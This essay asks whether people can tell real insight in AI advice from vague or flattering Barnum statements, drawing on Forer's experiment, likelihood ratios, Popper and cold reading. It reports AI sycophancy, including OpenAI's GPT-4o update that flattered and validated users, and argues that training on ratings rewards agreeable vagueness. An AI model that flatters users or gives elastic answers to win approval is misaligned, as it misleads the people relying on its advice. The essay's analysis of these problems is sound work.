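# Can people tell real insight in AI advice and forecasts from vague statements that flatter them?

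## What makes a statement informative, vague or flattering

People ask AI systems for advice on their plans, analyses of their businesses and forecasts, and the companies that build these systems often judge the answers by asking people how good they seem. Such judgements can be wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that many people will accept a description as an accurate portrait of themselves when it would fit almost anybody. This tendency is called the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, or the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) that he had given a whole class the same personality sketch and asked each student to rate it. Forecasts have a similar weakness, since a forecaster can word a prediction so loosely that no outcome would show it to be wrong. We therefore need to know whether the people who rate AI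 answers can tell such statements from real insight, and how to build an evaluation that penalises vague answers.

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot whether to rent a second site across town. A general answer might be: "A second site is a real opportunity, but expansion always carries risks. Costs may turn out higher than you expect, and much will depend on timing. You clearly care about quality, and if you keep that focus you'll be well placed to succeed." A specific answer might be: "I wouldn't sign the lease. At that rent, the new café has to sell about 300 drinks a day to break even, and your current one sells 180. I think there's a 15% chance that it covers its own costs within a year."

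The general answer describes expansion as a real opportunity with risks, which fits whether the new café thrives or closes. The owner will therefore find nothing false in it, now or in two years. The same text would also suit a dentist planning a second practice. The specific answer could be wrong in several places, including the break-even figure. So if a researcher asks the owner to rate each answer's accuracy, meaning how well it fits, the general one may well get the higher rating because it gives the owner nothing to disagree with. But the specific answer doesn't deserve a high mark just for being specific, since a chatbot can make up a break-even figure. The researcher needs a way to credit knowledge of this particular café, which the accuracy rating doesn't provide.

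### Fitting anyone, and fitting any outcome

A Barnum statement is presented as a description of one particular person, but most people would accept it as true of themselves. The name goes back to Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), which criticized the reports that clinical psychologists wrote from test results. Meehl thought many of these reports fitted the patient only because they were trivial. A psychologist who writes that a known psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others will nearly always be right, even without giving the test. The statement is safe because its base rate, meaning how often it is true in the whole group under consideration, is high. Meehl also noticed that a report might contain one substantial and possibly mistaken inference among a dozen statements that nobody would dispute, and that the reader's confidence in those statements would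 carry over to the inference.

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reproduces the psychologist Sundberg's 1955 list of four varieties of Barnum statement. The right-hand column below adds an invented counterpart for each, of the kind found in forecasts and business analyses.

| Sundberg's type | Sundberg's example | Counterpart in a forecast or analysis |
|---|---|---|
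| Vague | "you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" | "The company will face some headwinds next year." |
| Double-headed | "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times" | "Growth should hold up, though a slowdown is possible." |
| Typical of the group | "you find that study is not always easy" | "This start-up has found it harder to hire good engineers than its founders expected." |
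| Favourable | "you are forceful and well-liked by others" | "Management understands its market and has the discipline to act on it." |

Readers may accept these sentences for different reasons. Nobody has defined how bad conditions must be to count as a "headwind", so readers can choose a threshold that fits the year's results. The two-sided forecast covers both directions. The line about hiring is clear and could be false of some start-ups, but it rarely is. Readers, especially the managers themselves, may accept the line about management because they want it to be true.

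The headwinds and the possible slowdown are examples of elastic statements, which a reader can take as correct whatever happens. Some elastic statements are also Barnum statements, which fit most people, but an elastic statement can be about a single person or firm as long as it fits most outcomes. For example, "The jump in the tin company's shares after the mine fire may continue or may reverse" could only be about one company, but it is consistent with any later share price.

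It is better to measure how many people accept a statement than to guess from its wording. In *A new look at an old phenomenon*, Davis (2005) took 441 personality statements from astrology books and asked 386 people whether each was true of them. Davis classed a statement as Barnum if more than 72.5% of both the men and the women endorsed it, and 150 statements met that threshold. Most of the 13 statements in Forer's famous sketch did not meet the usual definition of a Barnum statement, because relatively few of Davis's participants endorsed them.

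### Measuring information

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure in medical statistics of how informative a test result is. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of the result in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who don't. In their example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, against 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, which would raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease from 10% to about 69%. Smoking the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 to 40 years was almost equally common in patients with the disease (16.9%) and without it (16.7%). That ratio is 1.01, so learning this true and fairly detailed fact about a patient should barely change the doctor's estimate.

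The same measure works for descriptions and advice. Take a line written for one person, show it to that person and to others for whom nobody wrote it, and compare how often each group accepts it:

likelihood ratio = P(acceptance by the right person) ÷ P(acceptance by a wrong person)

Suppose 95% of the people a statement was written about accept it, and so do 95% of other people. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so acceptance carries no information. Now suppose 60% of the people a second statement was written about accept it, but only 10% of other people do. The ratio is 6, although far fewer people accept the statement. Imagine picking one person at random from a group of ten that includes one person the second statement was written about. Before the person you picked reads it, there is a 10% chance that it was written about them.

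| Line | Right people who accept | Wrong people who accept | Likelihood ratio | Chance of having found the right person, given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
| Specific and informed | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Specific but guessed | 5% | 5% | 1 | 10% |

(The last column comes from multiplying odds, so 1 to 9 becomes 6 to 9, or 40%.) An evaluation that ranks lines by how many of the right people accept them puts the general line first and the informed line far behind. The guessed line shows why an evaluation shouldn't reward detail by itself. Telling people at random that they grew up on a chicken farm is specific, but it carries no more information than telling them they value security.

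Rejection can also be informative. Since 40% of the right people and 90% of the wrong ones reject the informed line, a ratio of about 0.44, a "no" is mild evidence that this is the wrong person. A "no" to the general line provides as little evidence as a "yes".

If people's reactions to each line are independent, the lines' ratios multiply. Two informed lines with a ratio of 6 have a combined ratio of 36, which raises a 10% chance to 80%. Thirteen lines with a ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1, so a long Barnum sketch may feel more thorough than a short one but is no better at identifying a person.

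An informative statement can still be more likely false than true. Meehl gives the example of a test that picks up 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a hospital where a tenth of the patients have brain damage. A positive result is about 5.3 times as likely for a patient with brain damage as for one without. But among 1,000 patients the test will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 135, so a psychologist who writes "brain damage" after every positive result will be wrong more often than right. The café owner's specific answer could likewise be much better than no evidence and still be too unreliable to risk the business on.

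The ratio also depends on who counts as the wrong people. Trouble relating to others may somewhat distinguish psychiatric patients from the general public, but it hardly distinguishes one psychiatric patient from another. Similarly, "This company is losing money" is less informative when the comparison is with young start-ups than when it is with all companies. Anyone who designs an evaluation has to choose the comparison, and a careless choice will make banal statements look perceptive.

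### Popper on what a claim rules out

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case with his theory, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to suspect that the theory could explain any case. He gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, and a Freudian could attribute one to repression and the other to sublimation. Popper thought this constant fit, which Adler's admirers saw as the theory's great strength, was its weakness, because a theory that fits both men equally well doesn't help predict which of the two things a man will do.

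Popper used Einstein's theory of gravitation as a contrasting case. It predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out some possible events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry explains that the more informative a claim is, the less probable it is and the easier it is to test.

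Each thing a claim rules out tends to reduce the number of wrong cases it fits, which lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It usually lowers the numerator too, which is why acceptance among the right people fell from 95% to 60% in the example. Ruling out a lot is therefore not enough to make a claim informative. The guessed line rules out a great deal, but its ratio is 1. This is consistent with Popper, who was interested in bold claims that also come close to the truth, but an evaluation that rewarded boldness alone would encourage bold claims with no basis.

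Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler saw might one day find a place in a testable psychology. An adviser whose statements could fit many outcomes may also have real insight. A consultant who warns of "headwinds" may know exactly which customer is about to leave, but nobody can tell that from the warning.

### Uncertainty, general truths and flattery

Complaints about vague AI answers often confuse several things that need different treatment. The most damaging confusion is probably between elasticity and honest uncertainty. "There is a 30% chance that the new café covers its costs" is uncertain but exact. Like "the café may cover its costs", it allows for both outcomes, so what happens to one café can't refute it. The difference shows over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 100 separate events a 30% chance each and 60 of them happen, something is wrong with the forecaster's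 probabilities. If the forecaster had only written "may" each time, no number of events could show an error. Scoring rules for forecasts rely on this difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction in ordinary language between "two or four or six", which leaves the number open but has precise truth conditions, and "many", which does not.

An imprecise word can still be informative, though, and is not always elastic. Philosophers usually define a vague word as one with borderline cases, such as "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes this from ambiguity (a word with several meanings) and from generality (a word that covers many different things). It also notes that people often use "vague" to mean abnormally general, which is closer to the complaint about AI answers. Someone who hears that Safia is tall can't name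 Safia's height but will reasonably raise their estimate of it. Similarly, "sales will be poor" has no exact threshold, yet a record year would refute it. An evaluation that marked down every imprecise adjective would therefore give low scores to a good deal of sound advice.

General advice can also be true and useful. "Have a lawyer read the lease before you sign it" applies to the café owner, the dentist and nearly everyone else who rents premises. As a description of the café it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, but following it may save the owner more money than any remark about drinks per day. The likelihood ratio doesn't measure that benefit. A reader goes wrong by taking the advice as a sign that the adviser understands this particular business. Forer similarly pointed out that a universally valid statement about personality is true of the individual but describes the group. In a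 fair evaluation, general advice would be judged by whether it helps, and only statements that distinguish one case from another would get credit for insight.

Flattery is a separate matter again. It concerns whether the recipient will enjoy a statement, and a statement can be pleasant or unpleasant at any level of precision:

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Would fit almost any owner | "You have a real feel for what your customers want." | "You have sometimes put off a hard decision for too long." |
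| Could turn out wrong | "Your café will outsell the chain next door by Christmas, because your coffee is better." | "The new café will lose money every month of its first year, because your prices are too low." |

Forer's sketch contained plenty from the top right of this table, including lines about self-criticism and hidden insecurity. The bottom left matters as much because a test for vagueness wouldn't catch a chatbot that makes precise, cheerful and false predictions. Praise can also be deserved. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a faulty update to its GPT-4o model, describes the model validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger as well as flattering them.

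Vagueness and flattery are hard to separate. Davis found that people endorsed Barnum statements more when the statements seemed more socially desirable and when they seemed more generally true. Dickson and Kelly report a related objection to experiments that compare pleasant and unpleasant sketches, which is that when researchers make a statement more or less favourable, they usually also change how many people it is true of. People may endorse "you are kind to your friends" more than "you are cruel to your friends" because it is nicer, or because it is true of more people. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

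### How ratings shape AI models

Developers use human ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them, so a mistake in the ratings can end up in a model's behaviour. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, a language model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark which answer in each pair they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, which is a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices:

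P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If raters choose one answer over another 73 times in 100, its score should be about one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. They use the reward model in place of people because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and any taste the raters shared for agreeable generalities would affect every score.

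Companies also collect reactions from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers, and that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback in the faulty update of April 2025. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users rated it well in side-by-side trials.

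Psychologists worried about the same loop long before chatbots. Dickson and Kelly warn that clients' praise may reward clinicians more for vague, general interpretations than for accurate, specific ones. In both settings, the feedback comes from people looking at one case. A thumbs-up from the café owner is evidence about the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how readily the right person accepts the answer. The data don't include the denominator, which is how readily other people would accept it, because nobody has shown the café owner's answer to the dentist.

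## Experiments in which people rate descriptions of themselves

Forer's classroom study shows how readily people accept a text that wasn't written for them. Forer recalls an argument with a night-club graphologist who had offered to read his handwriting. The graphologist cited clients' agreement with their readings as proof that the method worked. Forer suggested that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

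### One sketch for 39 students

Forer told his introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test built on lists of hobbies, reading matter, job duties and secret hopes, and the students asked to take it. A week later, each of the 39 students received a typed sketch with their name on it, but the sketches were otherwise identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. A quiz was scheduled for the same day, so he could have the students sit two seats apart without making them suspicious.

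The students rated how well the test revealed personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). They used the same scale to rate how far the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics, then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students giving the sketch this rating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 4.26 |
| Students giving the test this rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 13 | 4.31 |

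The marks for single statements show that the students did not agree with everything. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 18 accepted the statement about problems of sexual adjustment, and only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The average student accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Only two students accepted all 13, but 16 gave the sketch a perfect 5, so at least 14 gave it a perfect rating without accepting every statement.

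Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test showed no such relationship. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that when a sketch agrees even minimally with how people see themselves, they accept all of it and then uncritically accept the test too.

Forer called checking a psychologist's conclusions by asking the client whether they are right "personal validation", and he considered it a fallacy. For this check to work, clients would have to be objective about themselves and understand other people well enough to know what sets them apart. Forer expected overall ratings to mislead more than ratings of single statements. He wanted psychologists to confirm a variety of predictions that distinguish one client from another, which is close to asking for a high likelihood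 ratio.

The experiment supports his point about the sketch better than his point about the test. The students rated the test only after reading the sketch, so nobody knows what they thought of it beforehand. Some of them may have given it a 4 because they trusted their lecturer, who had designed it and discussed it in class.

Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower number, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, if researchers wait until an answer's faults have come out to ask people how much it impressed them, the ratings they get will probably be too low.

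*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024) reports a much larger replication. Five cohorts of psychology undergraduates, totaling 2,269 students, took a fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. The test included statements such as "I tend to procrastinate" and, according to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, a section on life dreams that included winning the lottery and living forever. The researchers told the students that the test was validated and state-of-the-art. Afterwards, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

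These percentages concern the test, so they correspond to the lower row of Forer's table, where all 39 students gave ratings above the midpoint. The effect in the larger study is weaker but far better established. The result is ambiguous in the same way as Forer's, because students whose teachers have told them a test is validated have some reason to believe it before they read their results.

### Labels, compliments and computer printouts

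Later experimenters kept Forer's procedure and changed one part of it at a time. Snyder and Larson (1972) told some people that a general sketch described them specifically, and told others that it was generally true of people. According to Dickson and Kelly's review, the first group rated the sketch as a more accurate description of themselves. Forer's study could not separate the effect of the statements' truth from the effect of how he presented them. In Snyder and Larson's experiment, both groups rated equally general statements, so the difference must come from what they were told about the sketch.

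Dickson and Kelly list six studies that repeated this result, although Snyder was an author of four of them. Two other experiments showed no significant difference, though one had a trend in the same direction. In the other, Hinrichsen and Bradley (1974) matched their groups by trust in psychological tests, and every group rated the sketch between good and excellent, whatever its label. The label probably raises acceptance, but people readily accept these sketches without it.

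Other researchers have asked people to rate a sketch twice, once as a description of themselves and once as a description of people in general. In *Evaluation de l'influence de l'anxiété sur l'acceptation d'interprétations générales de personnalité* (Desrochers, 1982), 40 people answered 40 questions at a computer terminal and then read a general sketch on the screen. On nine-point scales, they rated the sketch 6.35 on average as a description of themselves and 5.37 as a description of people in general. These averages are hard to reconcile, because a sketch that fits nearly everyone who reads it should fit people in general about as well, unless the 40 participants were unusual.

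The most likely explanation is that people know their own doubts and weaknesses but don't see other people's. Colby College's *The Barnum Effect* (2018) describes a 1985 experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which undergraduates underestimated how common personality traits were in others, even though researchers had warned them to allow for how little they knew. That would make users less reliable judges of whether an AI system's answer is specific to them. For example, a café owner who has never seen another café's accounts can't easily tell which of their worries other café owners share.

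People also accept a description more readily when it compliments them. In Desrochers's experiment, half the participants read a favourable sketch and half an unfavourable one. Ratings across both questions averaged 6.45 for the favourable sketch and 5.27 for the unfavourable one. Dickson and Kelly found only one study in which people accepted favourable and unfavourable sketches equally. Its experimenters had relied on judges to interpret participants' comments. When later researchers asked participants directly, acceptance was higher for the favourable sketch.

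But the favourable sketches may also have been true of more people. Rutledge (1995), in *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures*, notes that Snyder and Shenkel (1976) found no significant effect of favourability once they controlled for base rates. Rutledge's own experiment compared Forer's sketch with a more favourable version and also found no significant difference. But it had only 35 students, and ratings of the standard sketch were already high, so it could easily have missed one. People do accept favourable sketches more readily, but it isn't clear how much of this is because they like praise.

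The apparent source of a sketch matters less than researchers expected. Ulrich and colleagues (1963) had students give personality tests to their friends and return a Barnum sketch as the result. The friends knew that the students were inexperienced, but they rated the sketch 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment in which a psychologist delivered it. Collins and colleagues (1977) gave one group supposed results from a valid personality test and another group supposed results from a satirical one. The average ratings, 4.06 and 3.84, did not differ significantly. *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976) found no difference between sketches that supposedly came from psychological tests, handwriting analysis and astrology.

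Computers did no better than people. Snyder and Larson gave some participants a computer printout and others a handwritten report, and found only a slight, non-significant tendency to rate the printouts as more accurate. Baillargeon and Danis (1984) thought that a computer's prestige might at least make people accept unfavourable descriptions, but their data didn't support this. In a third study, by Orpen and Jamotte (1975), the average was 3.48 for analysis by a computer and 3.48 for analysis by a psychologist. (Dickson and Kelly give 2.37 for a fellow student and describe the differences as non-significant. The gap is so wide that either the figure or the verdict is probably wrong.)

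People trust some sources more than others. Rutledge asked students beforehand how much confidence they would place in each source, on a scale from 1 to 10. Clinical psychologists with doctorates averaged 7.2, clinicians with master's degrees 5.5 and computers 4.9. But the students then rated their sketches about equally highly, whichever source they thought had produced them. People have little need to ask who wrote a statement if it matches what they know of themselves.

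The source does seem to matter when the description is unfavourable. Halperin and colleagues (1976) attributed favourable and unfavourable sketches to an experienced psychologist with a doctorate, a psychologist with a master's degree and one year of clinical work, or a technician at a mental health centre. The source made little difference to how far people accepted the favourable sketch, but they accepted the unfavourable one less when it was attributed to the technician.

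These experiments are a weak guide to how people treat chatbots. In 1972, a printout was a page of text that couldn't answer questions, and few people had used the machine that produced it. Experiments with fake AI predictions are more relevant. The older experiments do establish that a generic text can get a high accuracy rating without a prestigious source.

### Accurate, but not about me in particular

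Greene (1977) thought that psychologists had been asking the wrong question, because a participant who calls a description accurate has not claimed that it is special to them. Greene therefore asked students to rate how well a general sketch described their personality, them as unique people, and another student in the class. The students rated it as accurate, but not as a description of them as unique people, and they thought it could describe a classmate as well. Dickson and Kelly consider it clear that students can assess both the accuracy and the triviality of such a sketch when asked.

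Snyder, Handelsman and Endelman (1978) criticised this study on conceptual, methodological and statistical grounds, and Greene defended it. Desrochers, who reviews the exchange, argues that the two sides were partly discussing different things. Snyder's group believed that people accept flattering sketches because they need to feel different from others. Greene asked whether people can recognise a sketch that isn't specific to them, and a person who has that need could still recognise such a sketch.

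A more practical worry is that asking students whether a sketch describes them "as a unique person" may make them suspect that it doesn't, and they might then mark down any text at all. Harris and Greene (1984) addressed this by using three kinds of feedback: genuine results from the students' California Psychological Inventory, an established personality test; false results, made by inverting the scores; and Barnum statements. Students rated the Barnum feedback as more accurate but less individual than either of the other kinds. If the question had merely made them suspicious, they should have marked down all three.

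Rating the same descriptions for accuracy would therefore have put the Barnum text first, but rating them for uniqueness, meaning whether a description fits this person better than it fits other people, would have put it last.

Uniqueness ratings can also mislead. The inverted feedback was wrong, yet it scored higher on individuality than the Barnum feedback. An evaluation that used uniqueness ratings alone would therefore reward inventions like the remark about the chicken farm. The evaluation also needs a measure of truth, and accuracy ratings alone aren't enough because the generic text receives the highest ones.

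Two later studies seem to contradict Greene, though neither does so convincingly. Rutledge found a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and uniqueness ratings, and concluded that the results failed to corroborate Harris and Greene. But Harris and Greene had compared ratings of Barnum sketches with ratings of genuine feedback, and all of Rutledge's students received a Barnum sketch. The correlation shows that students who thought their sketch more accurate also tended to think it more unique, but it doesn't show how they would have rated genuine feedback. In the uniqueness question, Rutledge also told students that an effort had been made to fit the profile to them as individuals, which may have encouraged them to say that it did fit them that way.

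In the other study, *Belief in Astrology* (1991), French, Fowler and colleagues told 52 people, most of them sixth-form students, that they were comparing three computer programs for casting horoscopes. Each person read a horoscope based on their own date of birth, another participant's horoscope, picked at random, and a slightly shortened version of Forer's sketch.

| Text | Mean accuracy rating (1 to 5) | People who thought it was evidence for astrology |
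|---|---|---|
| Forer's sketch | 3.69 | 20 of 52 |
| Own horoscope | 3.08 | 11 of 52 |
| Random horoscope | 3.06 | 12 of 52 |

The participants also rated Forer's sketch as more personally applicable than the horoscopes, which French and colleagues took as a sign that people don't notice how general it is. This is hard to accept because of their scale, which ran from "very general" through "quite general" and "quite applicable to you personally" to "very applicable to you personally". Participants who thought the sketch fitted both everybody and themselves very well had no way to say so. Greene asked about generality and personal fit separately and got a different answer.

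Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may distinguish whether a description is accurate from whether it is unique to them only when a direct question draws their attention to the difference. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. People can recognise a generic description, but there is little sign that they do so unprompted, and asking for a thumbs-up or a star rating doesn't prompt them to.

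The ability also depends on what the rater knows. In an experiment by Schroeder and Lesyk (1976), people judged two descriptions of somebody else, one made of ten Barnum statements and the other of ten statements based on the MMPI, a long-established clinical personality test. The 14 doctoral students in clinical psychology rated the MMPI statements as more informative and more useful, while the 35 undergraduates rated the two sets about the same. People who judge AI answers to questions someone else asked are in a similar position, so those who don't know the subject may also fail to tell insight from vague statements.

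### Is it a mistake to agree?

Forer described his experiment as a demonstration of gullibility, and several researchers then looked for the kind of personality that makes people gullible, but found no simple profile. Layne (1979) argued that they had misunderstood the effect. According to Desrochers's summary, Layne's view was that people accept general descriptions because they are rational and can see that the descriptions are general. Dickson and Kelly similarly argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. If most Barnum statements are true of most people, agreeing with them is not a mistake, though crediting the test for their accuracy may be.

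Some of the statements are true. A student who agrees that they are sometimes critical of themselves is almost certainly right. But Davis found that people endorsed most of Forer's 13 statements less often than usual when they saw them outside a personality reading, and Rutledge cites earlier work by Baucom and Greene (1979) in which many commonly used sketches had base rates well below 100%. Some of the agreement in these experiments therefore needs another explanation, and Layne's own work from 1978 provides part of it. According to Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, Layne found that people accept statements more readily as feedback about themselves than as items in a questionnaire.

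There is good evidence that people consider whether a statement is true of them. Layne and Ally (1980) wrote a favourable sketch to suit emotionally stable students and an unfavourable one to suit neurotic students, and gave each sketch to half of each group. Each group accepted the sketch written for it more than the other group did. If people simply liked praise, the two groups should have responded alike to each sketch.

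Poškus ran a larger test of the same idea, in which 243 university students completed a 240-item personality questionnaire and received one of four profiles a few weeks later. One group got its real results, and another got inverted profiles that were as far from the real ones as possible. A third group got a uniformly positive profile, and a fourth got one that described everybody as average. The students rated the accuracy of their profiles on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median rating was 6 for the real, positive and average profiles and 5 for the inverted ones.

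This result gives some support to both sides. The students rated the inverted profiles significantly lower, so they were not accepting everything. In the group that received the positive profile, students who had scored higher on conscientiousness also gave higher ratings to the statement describing them as conscientious (the correlation was 0.57), and the pattern for extraversion was similar. But a typical student who received an inverted profile placed it on the accurate side of the scale, and students rated their real profiles, which were based on 240 answers, no higher than a profile that called everyone average.

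Some of the inverted profiles were only slightly wrong, though. Poškus told students who scored at or just above the average on a trait that they were low in it, and students just below the average that they were high in it. These students could reasonably have found such statements half true.

Poškus concludes that an overall accuracy rating has a rational part, which reflects the person's real traits, and a naive part, and recommends that researchers collect ratings of each statement so that they can subtract the rational part. This advice is useful, but it depends on people rating single statements rationally. If people accept a statement more readily because it is presented as feedback, those ratings will be partly naive too.

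A description can also change how people see themselves. Delaney and Woodyard (1974) gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those described as high then rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. It's hard to call agreement with a description rational when the description has changed the self-image people check it against. The experiment only measured what people said about themselves, so it doesn't show whether they also behaved differently.

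French and colleagues provide the best evidence that people wrongly credit the test. Twenty people took Forer's sketch as evidence for astrology, though it had nothing to do with their birth dates, and only 11 or 12 took a horoscope that way. The participants' prior trust in astrology can't explain the difference, because all three texts supposedly came from astrology programs. Desrochers also notes experiments by Snyder and colleagues in which, after receiving a general sketch, people had more confidence in psychological tests and thought the diagnostician more skilled.

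Layne's defence therefore works well for single statements and less well for overall ratings, and it doesn't justify the conclusions people draw about the source. Those conclusions matter most for anyone who collects ratings of AI answers. The café owner is reasonable to call the general answer accurate, but a company that treats this as a sign that its model understands cafés makes the same error as the 20 people who took Forer's sketch as evidence for astrology.

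### How praise could teach clinicians to be vague

Forer worried that a client's agreement affects the therapist as well as the client. He wrote that it can lull the therapist into a false sense of security and that it makes them more comfortable with what may be a dubious test. If praise rewards vague reports more than accurate ones, as Dickson and Kelly warned it may, clinicians' reports could even get worse with experience.

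Desrochers describes a study by Merrens and Richards (1970) in which students took an established personality test, the Personality Research Form. In one experiment, half the students received a general sketch and half received their real results. In a second, every student received both, as two paragraphs on the same page. Students clearly preferred the general sketch in both experiments. Some commented that it was specific.

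Merrens and Richards plausibly suggested that the general sketch doesn't conflict with how people see themselves, whereas real results point out how a person is unusual, which can sound like criticism. If so, a clinician who wants to be accurate is at a disadvantage whenever clients judge the report. Clients can object to any particular finding, and the clinician loses nothing by leaving one out, because clients don't know what is missing.

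The evidence for this argument about incentives is incomplete. Merrens and Richards measured which text students preferred. To show that praise makes clinicians' reports vaguer, a study would have to follow clinicians for several years and compare the reports of those who were praised with the reports of those who weren't. Clinicians are also influenced by other things, such as their supervisors and seeing patients fail to get better. A language model trained mainly on users' ratings has fewer such influences, so the concern applies more strongly to it.

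### What a study without decoys leaves open

Forer hadn't written the sketch about anyone in particular, so his experiment measured only how readily people accept a description that isn't of them, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Of the 39 students, 34 (87%) rated the sketch 4 or 5. Even if it had described a fortieth student who was certain to rate it 4 or 5, the ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15. With that ratio, a rating of 4 or 5 would raise the chance of having found the right person from 10% to about 11%. Forer was right that agreement with this sketch is almost worthless as evidence.

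But he could not tell whether the students would have recognised a real description of themselves. They might have rated it higher than the one from the astrology book, lower or the same. He also could not tell how much of the average rating of 4.3 came from true statements, compliments or trust in the lecturer.

A company that sends each customer an individual analysis and asks how accurate it is learns how customers rate their own analyses, but not how they would rate analyses written for other people. To measure that, it would have to give some customers a decoy, which is a text of the same kind written for somebody else.

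French and colleagues compared people's accuracy ratings of their own horoscopes with ratings of random ones. People gave their own horoscope an average of 3.08 and a stranger's 3.06, a difference that was not significant. The researchers needed the random horoscopes to see that, although people found their own moderately accurate, the birth date added no detectable accuracy.

A generic text can't serve as a decoy. Sundberg (1955) gave students their genuine MMPI results and a fake general sketch, and they picked out the genuine results no more often than chance. This doesn't prove that the results contained no information, because the sketch was also true of most of the students, and those who found that both texts fitted could only guess. When Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) instead gave students their actual profiles and inverted versions, seniors and graduate students reliably chose the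 actual ones. Second-year students failed in a first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but succeeded in a second. These students were choosing between true and false descriptions of themselves, which is easier than telling their own results from those of a similar classmate.

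## Observation of cold readers and of people who consult chatbots

Forer's students each received a page written in advance, whereas a fortune-teller can watch the client, ask questions and adjust what they say. A chatbot's answers also depend on what the user types. Cold reading is the fortune-teller's conversational technique for giving strangers the impression that the reader knows things about them. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* traces the term to mediums' slang from 1924 or earlier, in which a "cold" customer was one the fortune-teller had never met.

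In the classic account, *Cold Reading*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) recalls reading palms as a teenager to earn extra money. He didn't believe in palmistry at first, but became a firm believer after a few years of acting as if he did. Then Stanley Saks, who performed mind-reading acts professionally, suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Hyman tried this on a few clients, and the readings were as successful as ever. The test was crude because Hyman knew which readings he had reversed, but those readings should have gone noticeably worse if the lines on the palm had contributed much.

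### How a cold reading works

Cold readers set expectations before they start. Hyman advises them to make modest claims and to explain that success depends on the client's cooperation. The reader tells the client that the words may not come out exactly right, so the client should translate them into the terms of their own life. This gives the reader an excuse if the reading fails. It also makes the client search their memory for something that fits each statement, which Hyman considers the most important part of the method.

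Cold readers also memorise stock statements and choose ones that suit the client's age and circumstances. In the 1950s Hyman and his students collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students accepted as true of themselves, then asked other students how desirable and how general each one seemed. The most acceptable personality sketches combined about 75% desirable statements that seemed specific with about 25% undesirable ones that seemed general. The undesirable statements apparently made the sketch more plausible, so even if a text includes a few mild criticisms, the rest may be flattery.

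Skilled readers add guesses based on visible cues. Hyman repeats a story from the magician John Mulholland about a woman who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. The reader also guessed, correctly, that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. Few people would have repeated the story if the reader had been wrong.

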